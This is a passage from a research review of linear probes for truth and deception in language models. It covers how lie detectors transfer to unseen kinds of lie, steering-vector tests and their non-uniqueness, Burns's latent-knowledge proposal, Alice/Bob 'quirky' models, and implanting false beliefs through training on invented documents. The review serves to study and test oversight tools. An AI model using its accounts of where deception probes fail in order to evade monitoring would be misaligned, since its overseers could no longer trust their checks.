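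In tests by Poulis and colleagues, probes trained on easier tasks transferred poorly to harder ones. A probe trained to check whether two cities were in the same country scored 0.57 on a counting task with five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the harder task. The drop began with lists of three cities. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three operations.

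They infer that the model can do the harder counting task, since a probe trained on it reaches 0.82, but they did not check the model's own answers. If the model often can't work out the count while reading the sentence, it has no definite belief for a probe to find, and probes should score poorly.

Finally, they placed the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the directions found this way were almost at right angles to those found without the question. At some layers, a probe trained on the bare statements lost much of its accuracy on prompts with the question. The question also made some probes transfer better. At layer 25, probes trained on two-operation sums transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but averaged 0.96 with it.

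Some of the control experiments complicate the explanation. Keeping the question but leaving out "Answer:" gave directions close to the original ones. Replacing the question with the meaningless sentence "Green table running bright." while keeping "Answer:" also changed the directions, though less, and did not improve transfer. The word "Answer:" prepares the model to give a verdict, so the new direction may partly reflect the answer the model is about to give.

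Retraining a probe for each prompt can also exaggerate the prompt's effect. In his game with allies and rivals, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions. Probes retrained on ally conversations for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival conversations. A probe trained once and used for every wording stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, so most of the apparent change came from the retraining. But reusing a probe isn't always better. When the model had to work out the secret bit instead of reading it, probes from the original game fell as low as 0.282, while retrained ones reached 1.000.

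*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that truth probes on medical questions performed worse with negation or a different question source, while making the language more or less formal or technical left the direction largely intact.

### Testing on a kind of lie left out of training

The joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* was trained on labelled examples of sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, so its success on them doesn't show how well it would have done without that training. To find out whether a direction is general, researchers need to train a probe on all but one kind of lie and test it on the kind they left out.

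Al Zami and colleagues did this with six datasets. Five came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that models wrote, and the sixth contained pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The table gives average results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset | The same dataset | 0.983 |
| One dataset | Each of the other five | 0.732 |
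| Five datasets | The one left out | 0.850 |

Training on more varied data helped considerably. Probes trained on a single dataset did worse than chance on 6 of the 30 pairings. The average for probes trained on five datasets rises to 0.915 if we exclude false denials of knowledge, so those lies were much harder than the others to detect without training examples. Liu and colleagues (2024) trained on more than 40 datasets and report good transfer to new tasks. These results suggest that a direction fitted to many known domains will usually work on a new one, but may fail badly on a particular kind of lie.

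Variety doesn't help every method. Al Zami and colleagues also used directions that run from a model's average activation while it plays honest characters to its average while it plays deceptive ones, building on *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026). The existing version of this direction averaged 0.832 on the same datasets without training on any of them, and a version with ten more characters averaged 0.916. But when the larger set of characters answered 150 varied questions, the direction did worse than one based on the best single group of questions. On Qwen2.5-72B, the version with added characters scored 0.453, below ordinary single-dataset probes.

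Testing a probe on a dataset left out of training does not rule out a superficial clue that appears in both datasets. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a small Qwen model's honest and false replies about 12 facts in each of three subjects: geography, science and history. The best probes transferred perfectly between subjects, and probes trained on geography scored at least 0.965 on science at every layer. The paper concedes that the probes may have learned a difference in how honest and false replies were worded. High scores in even the earliest layers make this more likely, because the model has done little processing by then.

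The wording-only baseline proposed by Garg helps to detect such clues. When it was trained on Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, it got every one wrong, presumably because it had learned that statements beginning with a big number are true. On the same test, Marks and Tegmark's own probes were 7% accurate for the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate for the 70-billion-parameter model. A probe that relied only on the wording would have scored near zero, so the larger model's probe must have picked up something else as well, even though 55% is close to chance.

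Conversely, a high score on the false denials of knowledge means little, because nearly all the lies in this dataset say that the model doesn't know, while most of the honest answers say that it does. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. Some random directions do even better, and the range containing 95% of them extends up to 0.926.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore isolated the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The upper end of the range for random directions was now 0.733. Their three main character directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, no better than the best random ones. The layer-40 probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.779. However, the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so a probe may detect a difference between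 the questions.

A fair test should also fix the layer, sign and threshold in advance, because a real detector has no labels from the new domain to choose them with. The layer-40 probe ranked the lies above most of the honest answers in the dataset (AUROC 0.936 on all the denials), but it flagged none of the 139 lies at a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

The test data must also include cases where competing features disagree, such as the conversations with rivals in Jayabahu's game. If a probe trained on allies has an AUROC of a for the true bit with rivals, its AUROC for the required answer is 1 − a, because the two are always opposite there. An AUROC near zero for the true bit then shows that the probe detects the required answer, not that the model no longer represents the truth. Jayabahu recommends training on both kinds of conversation, but this requires labelled examples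 of deception, which nobody has for undiscovered kinds of lie.

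## Can changing activations show which direction the model uses?

A probe may classify statements well using information that the model never uses. To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the model's activations and observe its output. If later layers use some direction to determine whether a statement is true, moving a false statement's activation along that direction should make the model treat the statement as true.

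### Choosing the activations to change

Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect whether the model labels a statement true or false. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled statements about cities, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a prompt that had "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

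Replacing activations had a large effect in three places: the city's name, the end of the statement and its full stop, and the end of the prompt, where the activations already encode the answer. Marks and Tegmark chose to intervene in the second place because activations there can reflect the whole statement and come before those that encode the answer. In LLaMA-2-70B, these activations mattered for statements about cities, but they did not stand out in the same test on statements about Spanish words.

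### The normalised indirect effect

The main experiment used the Spanish words. Each prompt contained two labelled examples, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" marked "TRUE", and then a new statement for the model to label. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. It is D₁ for true statements and D₀ for false ones when nobody intervenes. If adding a vector to the activations of false statements changes their average to D*, the normalised indirect effect is

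(D* − D₀) / (D₁ − D₀)

Suppose D₁ is 0.8 and D₀ is −0.6, and adding the vector raises the value for false statements to 0.5. The effect is 1.1 / 1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 0 means the vector did nothing, and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. For the reverse experiment, the researchers subtract the vector from the activations of true statements, and the formula becomes (D₁ − D*) / (D₁ − D₀).

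Running both experiments helps rule out the possibility that the intervention merely damaged the model. If the damage made the model always give the two labels equal probability, D* would be 0 both times, and the effects would be 0.43 and 0.57. These add up to 1, as they must whenever both experiments end at the same D*. A sum above 1 means that false statements now score higher on average than true ones. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, likewise describes the two-way test as more specific evidence of causal use than classification accuracy.

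### What moved the labels

Marks and Tegmark took directions from several datasets, none of which contained the Spanish statements. The table shows the effects of adding each direction to false statements and of subtracting it from true ones.

| Training data | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
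| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger" | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
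| "Larger" and "smaller" | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Changing activations along a direction learned from cities reversed most of the smaller model's labels for Spanish words. This is better evidence of a shared representation than a probe's accuracy on both subjects, because the change affected the model's later layers.

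The two directions learned from cities classify the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model one had several times the effect of the other. So we can't predict from accuracy which direction will change the labels. The comparison also depends on the length of each vector. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average activation for false statements gives the same output from its own probe as the average activation for true statements. The mean-difference vector is then the full difference between the two averages. The logistic regression vector is the projection of that difference onto its own direction, so it is shorter unless the two directions are the same.

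In the earlier example with statements about Europe, the steps are (4, 0) for the mean difference and (2, −2) for logistic regression. A false statement about Europe starts at (−1, 1). The first step moves it to (3, 1), where true statements about Europe lie, and the second moves it to (1, −1), where true statements about other places lie. The second step has half the effect of the first if later layers use only the first number to determine truth, but the same effect if they subtract the second number from the first. The low scores for logistic regression may therefore reflect short steps as well as a poor direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap between the methods was mostly gone.

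Accuracy was misleading in the number comparisons too. Adding the "smaller" statements made probes more accurate on Spanish words but their directions much less effective in the 13-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it.

The result for likely text is the hardest to reconcile with a causal reading. Although this direction makes a poor truth probe, in the smaller model it moved the labels more than the mean-difference direction from "larger" and "smaller" statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because likely and true almost coincide on the Spanish statements. An experiment on the negated versions, where the correlation is reversed, could separate the effects of likelihood and truth. In the larger model, the effects of 0.68 and 0.27 add up to only 0.95, so true and false statements ended up with nearly the same average, as they would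 if the vector had only made the model worse at the task.

More recent experiments include newer models and better controls. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that mean-difference vectors switched the labels of almost all statements in every model it tested except Qwen. That result comes from the layer and strength that switched the most labels, so it shows what is possible with tuning. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fixed a direction for correct answers using 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. The direction shifted the outputs by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest negative and positive settings. A random direction shifted them by −0.8 points, and a direction at right angles to the learned one shifted them by −0.3 points. Neither of these shifts was distinguishable from zero. The learned direction also beat the controls by at least four points in all six models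 tested.

### General and specialised directions

Ying and colleagues had found one direction that separates true from false across all their domains, along with others that work in only one. To test whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses them, they took 1,024 factual questions with verified answers and paired each answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a direction at layer 15 and measured the change in

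log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The specialised directions raised the log of the ratio between the correct answer's probability and the wrong answer's by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the ratio by about 1.05. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07, which multiplies the ratio by about 0.93. Both effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11, and close to zero where it favoured the wrong one. The specialised directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but increased the wrong one's probability more.

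Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The general direction was also trained on sycophantic lies, so it may mix factual truth with something irrelevant to trivia questions. In support of this, the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. They also suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specialised ones, which a probe can detect even though only the specialised ones affect the output. It could be a sum of specialised directions they didn't test, but not of those they did, because they removed the general directions from the activations before looking for specialised ones, which put the specialised directions at right angles to the general ones.

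The experiment may also have tested the wrong task. The directions came mostly from activations over complete statements, where a model could represent whether the statement it has just read is true. Answering a trivia question instead requires recalling a name. A model might use a general truth direction to label statements, as in Marks and Tegmark's prompts, but not to recall names. Ying and colleagues describe the effects as modest because steering changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers. Small average effects, whether positive or negative, are weak evidence of which directions a model uses.

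### Vectors that the model can't tell apart

Even when adding a steering vector has a large, reliable effect on a model's output, other vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove this in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* for changes small enough that the model's later layers respond approximately linearly. The output scores then change by approximately Jv, where v is the steering vector and J, the Jacobian, is a matrix showing how much each number in the activation affects each output score.

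Suppose that an activation has three numbers and the output has two scores, one for "TRUE" and one for "FALSE".

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the "TRUE" score | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect on the "FALSE" score | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding v = (2, 0, 0) raises the "TRUE" score by 2 and leaves the "FALSE" score alone. Adding n = (1, 1, −1) changes neither score, because the third number cancels the first in the top row of J and the second in the bottom row. The vectors with no effect make up the null space of J. Since J(v + kn) = Jv for any number k, every vector of the form (2 + k, k, −k) has the same effect on the scores as v. Setting k = −2 gives (0, −2, 2), which is at right angles to v.

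The two vectors can classify the same statement differently when used as probes. On the activation (1, 1, 0), v gives a score of 2 and (0, −2, 2) gives −2, so with a threshold at zero, v classifies the statement as true and (0, −2, 2) classifies it as false. Roger's orthogonal probes had similar accuracy, while these orthogonal vectors have the same effect on the output but classify differently. Steering can therefore show the effect Jv without showing which vector in the family, if any, matches how the model represents truth. Choosing the shortest vector in the family, here about (1.33, −0.67, 0.67), would be only a convention.

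The example has a null space because the activation has more numbers than there are output scores. In real models, an activation has roughly 4,000 numbers and there are 50,000 possible next tokens, each with its own score, so there may be no vector with exactly zero effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that outputs vary in far fewer than 4,000 ways, which would leave many vectors with almost no effect.

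A bigger gap is that J depends on the prompt. The definition of equivalent vectors requires the same output for every prompt and every strength, but the null-space argument covers only small changes on a single prompt. Suppose that on a second prompt the "TRUE" score depends only on the first number and the "FALSE" score only on the third. Adding v still raises "TRUE" by 2, but adding (0, −2, 2) now raises "FALSE" by 2. The model ignores only the zero vector on both prompts. The proof therefore shows that steering results on one prompt can't identify a vector, but leaves open how much the vector could still vary given results from thousands of varied prompts.

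Venkatesh and Kurapath also point out that one could multiply all the activations at a layer by an invertible matrix and undo this in the next layer's weights without changing what the network computes. This gives a different vector, but in a different network with the same behaviour. Someone studying a particular model needs to know whether two vectors are equivalent in that same network, and this change doesn't show that they are.

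### Adding a random orthogonal vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for equivalent vectors in practice by steering Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards formality, politeness and humour. For each trait, v was the difference in activations between two opposite prompts, such as requests for a formal and an informal message, averaged over 50 pairs. They generated text with v, and again with v plus a random vector at right angles to it. They then scored the texts using lists of typical words and features of style.

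With ten random vectors per trait, the average scores differed by about 0.08 standard deviations on Qwen and 0.10 on Llama, well below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect. A random orthogonal vector used without v also had 96% to 101% of v's measured efficacy.

This last figure undermines the explanation it is meant to support. If the model ignores the orthogonal vector, adding it to v should change nothing. But using it alone should also have no effect, so its efficacy should be near 0%. A value near 100% more likely means that the scores were about the same whichever vector the researchers added. For formality, they describe differences of up to about 0.02 as less than 2.5%, which implies that scores were near 0.9 out of 1 and v could raise them only slightly.

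Other details support the same conclusion. Venkatesh and Kurapath expected equivalent vectors to give highly correlated scores, but the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. Random variation in the generated text could partly explain the low correlations. They also scaled the orthogonal part so that the combined vector was about as long as v. By Pythagoras' theorem, a combined vector 5% longer than v has an orthogonal part about a third as long as v, and points within 18 degrees of v. If they did not also shrink v, the two vectors they compared were already similar.

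The control in *The Confidence Manifold* fits the null-space account better. Changing activations along the learned direction worked, while changing them along the orthogonal direction had no effect, as one would expect if the model ignores most random directions.

The paper has appeared in several versions, including one titled *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. One workshop abstract reports 95–100% efficacy for orthogonal perturbations and includes a warning about monitoring deployed systems for drift. Another abstract describes their efficacy only as "near-equivalent" and gives more weight to the assumptions that would make a vector unique.

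### Assumptions that would restore uniqueness

Venkatesh and Kurapath list four such assumptions, each of which is meant to be sufficient.

- **Independence.** The traits behind the activations vary independently and don't follow bell curves. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, can then recover each trait's vector up to its length and order.
- **Sparsity.** The true vector has very few nonzero entries. In the family (2 + k, k, −k), only (2, 0, 0) has a single nonzero entry, so this assumption selects v.
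- **Several environments.** Researchers observe the same trait across prompts, models or layers in which misleading correlations change and the real signal doesn't. The second prompt in the example shows how this can work, since only k = 0 gives the same effect on both prompts.
- **Consistency across layers.** A known rule relates the vector at one layer to the vector at the next, which adds further equations.

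They leave a full experimental comparison of these conditions to future work. For truth, varying the prompts is the easiest condition to justify, because researchers already have many kinds of true and false statements. Sparsity is harder to justify, because it depends on the axes used to describe the activations. *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the sparsity condition using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to represent activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary.

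Shukla (2026), in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, used such dictionaries to check existing steering vectors for 950 concepts on Gemma-2-2B-IT. If a vector represents a concept, its description should include the dictionary's direction for that concept. The matching direction appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than chance. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly orthogonal to the matching directions. This is strong evidence that a vector can steer well without resembling the feature it is supposed to represent. It doesn't show that the vectors work through an unrelated mechanism, because two orthogonal vectors can have identical effects, and the dictionary may describe the concepts badly.

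### Changing an answer without changing a belief

A successful intervention rules out one explanation of a probe's accuracy, which is that the probe uses information the model's later layers don't respond to. It doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction, because adding a vector can produce activations that no real text produces. In the Europe example, adding (2, −2) to a false statement about another place gives (−1, −3), which matches none of the four kinds of statement. The model will still output something, but that output may reveal little about how it handles ordinary statements. A failed intervention is also inconclusive, because the change may have been too small or made at the wrong layer.

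Even if the model uses the direction, it may do so to report an answer rather than to represent what is true. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models while they stated their confidence about a problem without solving it. Stated confidence rose and fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the vector over a wide range. The vector changed the number a model reported even though there was no solution for it to affect.

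*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that, in simple contexts, steering along one "behavioral factuality" direction made a model more likely to answer "yes" to every question, although the correct answer to half of them was "no". On questions about chakras, the effect of steering with an empty prompt was the opposite of its effect after a full conversation about chakras. Someone who tested only true statements in a simple context could have mistaken the increase in "yes" answers for evidence that the direction represents truth.

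Marks and Tegmark's design gives some protection against this. They took their directions from plain statements, without asking the model to judge them, and changed activations over the statement rather than the answer. But they measured only how the model labelled the statement. Their vectors could have changed a representation of whether the statement is true, whether people accept it, or which label it should get in this prompt, and any of these changes would have moved the probability of "TRUE".

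An intervention that changes a model's belief should change more than how the model labels a statement. Suppose an intervention makes a model label "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'goat'" as "TRUE". If the model now believes this, it should also reject the negated statement, translate "carne" as "goat" in a new sentence, and describe a dish of "carne" as containing goat. If it still translates the word as "meat", the intervention has probably changed only the label. Passing all these tests would be much better evidence of a changed belief than the label alone, though a model playing someone who believed that "carne" meant "goat" would pass them too.

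## Can a model's own belief be told apart from what a person or character would say?

If a model can play a character who thinks that "carne" means "goat", a probe trained on its activations might find the character's beliefs instead of the model's own. In 2022, Burns proposed further tests meant to distinguish a model's beliefs from what a human would say, which is one such alternative.

### Burns's proposal

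The proposal concerns a future model that is far better informed than people but still learns by predicting text. It rests on four guesses:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
2. Researchers can list them all by repeating a search like CCS and requiring each new feature to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
3. One feature on the list is the model's own belief.
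4. A few more bits of information, which researchers can get without labels, are enough to pick it out.

Burns expected the list to be short because a model represents what helps it predict text. On most questions, it helps to represent whether an answer is right and whether people would think it is right. It rarely helps to work out what a specific person, such as Bill Gates, would think unless the prompt calls for it.

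It is less obvious why a predictor of human text would represent truths that no human knows. Burns imagined a prompt of many very hard questions, each followed by its correct answer. A good predictor should continue with more correct answers if it can work them out, so it would need to represent whether an answer is correct, much as it represents whether the author of a review is in a good mood. He was 75–80% confident that future models will either represent truth in this simple way or be easy to modify so that they do, and most of that confidence came from the second possibility.

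One bit of information can halve a list of candidates. Burns imagined needing one to three bits, which would pick one feature out of two to eight, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not be much worse. (Roger's estimate of at least 20 bits came from counting directions that worked on existing models.)

One correctly labelled statement on which two features disagree is normally enough to supply the single bit needed to choose between them. But here people have to supply the labels. Wherever the best-informed people know the answer, a feature for what they would say and a feature for what a well-informed model believes will both match the label. More labels of this kind would never separate the two features, so Burns needed another source of information.

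### Questions nobody can answer

He suggested using questions that only a superhuman model could answer, such as whether a compound that nobody has made would dissolve in water. A feature that tracks human opinion should score near the midpoint between true and false on these questions, while a feature that tracks the model's belief should score close to one end or the other. The scores below are invented.

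| Statement | What people would say | What the model believes |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Humans have exactly five senses. | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| This unmade compound dissolves in water. | 0.50 | 0.95 |

One commenter objected that people are often confident when they shouldn't be, as with the belief that humans have five senses, so a feature for human opinion could also yield confident predictions. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no opinion. That seems right, but the test has other weaknesses.

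CCS scores are a poor measure of confidence because the training favors extreme scores. Suppose that a direction for human opinion gives projections of about 4 and −4 on easy questions, but only 0.2 and −0.2 on hard ones, where only noise is left. A projection of 0.2 gives a score of 0.55, which is close to the undecided value of 0.5. But if training makes the weights 20 times longer, the same projection becomes 4 and the score rises to 0.98. Researchers could avoid this by comparing the projections on hard questions with those on easy ones, since their ratio doesn't depend on the length of the weights.

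The test also requires the model to have a belief about whether the sentence it is reading is true. Burns worried that a model might understand something better than people do without connecting that understanding to language, like MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games that well. In that case, neither feature would clearly mark the sentence as true or false.

The test also doesn't exclude a character who knows more than people. Burns considered one such case, in which the model represents both its own belief and what a misaligned AI would say. Suppose researchers have found both features but can't tell which is which. The two disagree exactly where the imagined AI lies. Burns guessed that simulating a deliberate liar involves keeping track of the lies, so the disagreements should be easier to predict from the activations that simulate the liar than from the ones behind the model's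 own belief. He offered this as a rough sketch. In practice, all of a model's features share the same activations when it processes a single prompt, and it's not clear how to divide those activations between the liar and the model's own belief.

Another commenter suggested using logical consistency to choose between candidates. Working out a consistent imaginary world takes effort, so a model might keep its own beliefs more consistent than those of its characters. This could help rule out crude characters, but it would do little to rule out a character who agrees with the model about everything except the question at hand.

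### How many characters does a model represent?

Huben objected in 2022 that there would be many more truth-like features than Burns hoped. He took Burns to expect about three, one for humans and two for superhuman AIs, aligned and misaligned. Because language models are good at role-play, Huben thought there could be hundreds, including superhuman versions of many political outlooks. These would disagree in complicated ways, and the majority could be wrong. CCS also made errors on 29% of questions, so it would be hard to know which disagreements were real. Huben allowed that the model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the others, but he wanted to see this tested by experiment.

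Farquhar and colleagues made the same objection, arguing that the beliefs of many people and groups are useful for predicting text and that each set of beliefs can be consistent. In a later online discussion of the paper, they added that the characters need not be human. A very capable model might represent the views of another AI nearly identical to itself but wrong about one thing, because imagining being wrong is a useful way to reason. They thought it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from everyone else's, but they had tried and failed to think of a way to search for that difference.

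The two sides may be thinking of different prompts. Burns was describing what a model represents on a random question, and he made an exception for prompts that ask about somebody. Farquhar and colleagues expect some features to appear only when the prompt introduces them, as with Alice's opinion in their experiments. If both are right, a list of truth-like features found using neutral questions might be short and still omit features for opinions that matter when the model is in use, such as those a user expresses throughout a long conversation.

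The length of the list also depends on whether one counts features or directions. One of Burns's commenters imagined a model that stores claims in groups, such as those that Democrats accept and Republicans don't. Suppose the model computes a number for each group, which is 1 for a claim in the group, −1 for its negation and 0 for everything else. A direction can then give each group a positive or negative weight, and every combination of signs gives claims and their negations opposite scores. With 100 groups there are 2¹⁰⁰ such directions, and it would take 100 bits to pick one. A reply pointed out that a model can't compute exponentially many features, because it has a limited number of parameters, but the model in the example computes only 100. Burns's guess was about the features a model computes, whereas his method of listing them searches for directions, which can be far more numerous.

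There is little direct evidence that unsupervised methods find the beliefs of whole groups. Farquhar and colleagues wrote statements combining a political stance with mistaken beliefs, hoping that CCS would find the beliefs of the people who hold that stance. It produced mostly inconsistent and inaccurate probes. In a poll, five of the six authors gave these probabilities:

| Claim | Probability |
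|---|---|
| CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for implementing alignment strategies | over 95% |
| The same is true of unsupervised methods based on consistency in general | 70% |
| CCS does sometimes find the beliefs of other entities, despite the failed experiment | about 90–95%, with one author at 75% |

The last figure is high for a hypothesis that had just failed a test. They explained that the results were messy and that they were less confident than before. A messy experiment is a reason not to lower one's confidence very far, but it doesn't support the hypothesis, so the figure depends almost entirely on the general argument about predicting text.

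### Would a simple representation of truth be enough?

Paul Christiano was less worried about other truth-like features. In 2021, he and two colleagues had described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to find out what an AI knows when its output can't be trusted. Their main concern was a probe or other reporter that learns to work out which answer would look right to people and give it. Christiano commented that if a model represents truth along a direction, a linear probe that reads it off is far simpler than a probe that calculates what would look true. He thought stricter consistency checks should be able to exclude anything in between. He therefore cared much more about how simply a model represents truth than about whether the method uses labels.

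He thought it more likely than not that honest answers would stay simpler than calculated ones, at least until some time after models overtake people. He was less sure why a model that understands things people don't would represent sentences about those things in a simple way.

Christiano's argument works against a probe that would have to simulate a person itself, since a weighted sum can't do that. The argument is weaker if the model has already computed what some person would say and represents the result along another direction, because reading that direction is exactly as simple as reading truth.

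### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

To test whether a probe can recover the right answer when a model imitates someone who gets it wrong, researchers need a model that has learned that answer and a character whose errors they can predict. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a rule that produces plausible mistakes when it contained "Bob".

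| Task | Alice's answer | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sum right? | "True" for 12 + 34 = 46 | "True" for 12 + 34 = 56, where the first digit is one too high |
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | "No" for Sydney | "Yes" for Sydney, because its longitude is above zero |
| Is this review positive? | The reviewer's actual opinion | "Positive" if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |

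Twelve tasks and eight base models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters gave 96 trained models. These are small and old by current standards, but size may matter less here because the question is how the two characters share a model's knowledge.

The researchers trained seven kinds of linear probe on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. The right answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same with Alice but can differ with Bob, as with the allies and rivals in Jayabahu's game. When scored only on questions where the two characters disagree, a probe with an AUROC of 1 still gives the right answers, and one with an AUROC of 0 gives Bob's instead.

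Probes in the middle layers mostly kept giving the right answers, while some in later layers followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose AUROC on Alice's prompts was at least 95% of the way from 0.5 to the best layer's AUROC. If the best layer scored 0.90, for example, they would use the first layer to reach 0.88. This rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts, so someone could follow it in practice.

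They reported how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered:

(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe that has learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained and tested on Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder version, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was then 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap.

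| Probe, from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Mean difference on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Mean difference | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 60% |
| CCS | 54% |
| PCA | 54% |
| PCA, trained on all questions | 36% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% |

The bottom two rows count against Burns's view that an unsupervised method can handle hard questions by training on them. Training CCS on everything, including Bob's prompts and the hard questions, made it much worse. In its favour, CCS rarely switched to following the model's output. When it failed on Bob's prompts, it had usually done badly on Alice's too, where a researcher could have noticed the problem.

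Most of these probes can't have been tracking what the model was about to say. The hemisphere task also shows that the best method was following geography rather than whether the answer correctly described Bob's opinion. The prompt is "Does Bob think that Sydney is in the Northern hemisphere?", and "Yes" is an accurate answer because Bob does think so, yet the method still recovered 92% of the gap.

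But the experiment can't separate truth from what Alice would say, because Alice is always right. A probe that tracked her opinions would have scored the same. To separate the two, researchers would need facts that the model learned in its original training but that every character it was later trained to play gets wrong.

Mallen and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training probes to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts and testing them on Alice's. Again, the probes did not simply follow the model's output. This suggests that the model keeps information about Bob's answers even when it is answering as Alice, along directions that a linear probe can read. If so, Christiano's criterion of simplicity would not distinguish Alice's answers from Bob's. Some of this information may have nothing to do with Bob, though. Bob wrongly answers questions about hemispheres by whether a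 city's longitude is above zero, which is an ordinary fact that a model might represent anyway.

The experiment shows that a model's middle layers can retain the right answer even when the model answers falsely as Bob. Calling this knowledge the model's belief would also require showing that the model uses it to produce Bob's answers.

For some purposes, it is enough to detect that a model is behaving unusually, without determining what it believes. Mallen and colleagues recorded probe scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged new prompts whose scores formed an unusual pattern. With the best probes, this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. It worked less well on the three tasks where the model had barely learned to answer differently as Bob, so it was not just detecting Bob's name.

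### Facts implanted by training

Another approach is to change what a model believes and see whether a probe's output changes too. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried a system prompt designed to be as convincing as possible and a method that edits the model's weights.

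They used four kinds of fact, from the most to the least believable:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group
- false but conceivable events from before that date, such as a golfer turning down a contract
- technical claims that sound right, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air
- claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance

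They then trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. An implanted fact counted as a success if the probe classified the false claim as true and the corresponding true claim as false. Most of the facts implanted by documents met this criterion, but the most absurd ones did not.

The probe was tracking something about the model rather than truth itself, since the world had not changed. That is what a belief probe should do. But the system prompt had much the same effect on the probe, even though the prompted model gave up its apparent belief easily. When Slocum and colleagues told it to answer from common sense and first principles, or had another model argue with it for four turns, it often went back to the truth. The model trained on invented documents usually didn't, and tended to argue back, citing details from those documents. An ordinary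 truth probe can therefore give the same reading for a claim that the model will defend and for one that it accepts only because the prompt says so.

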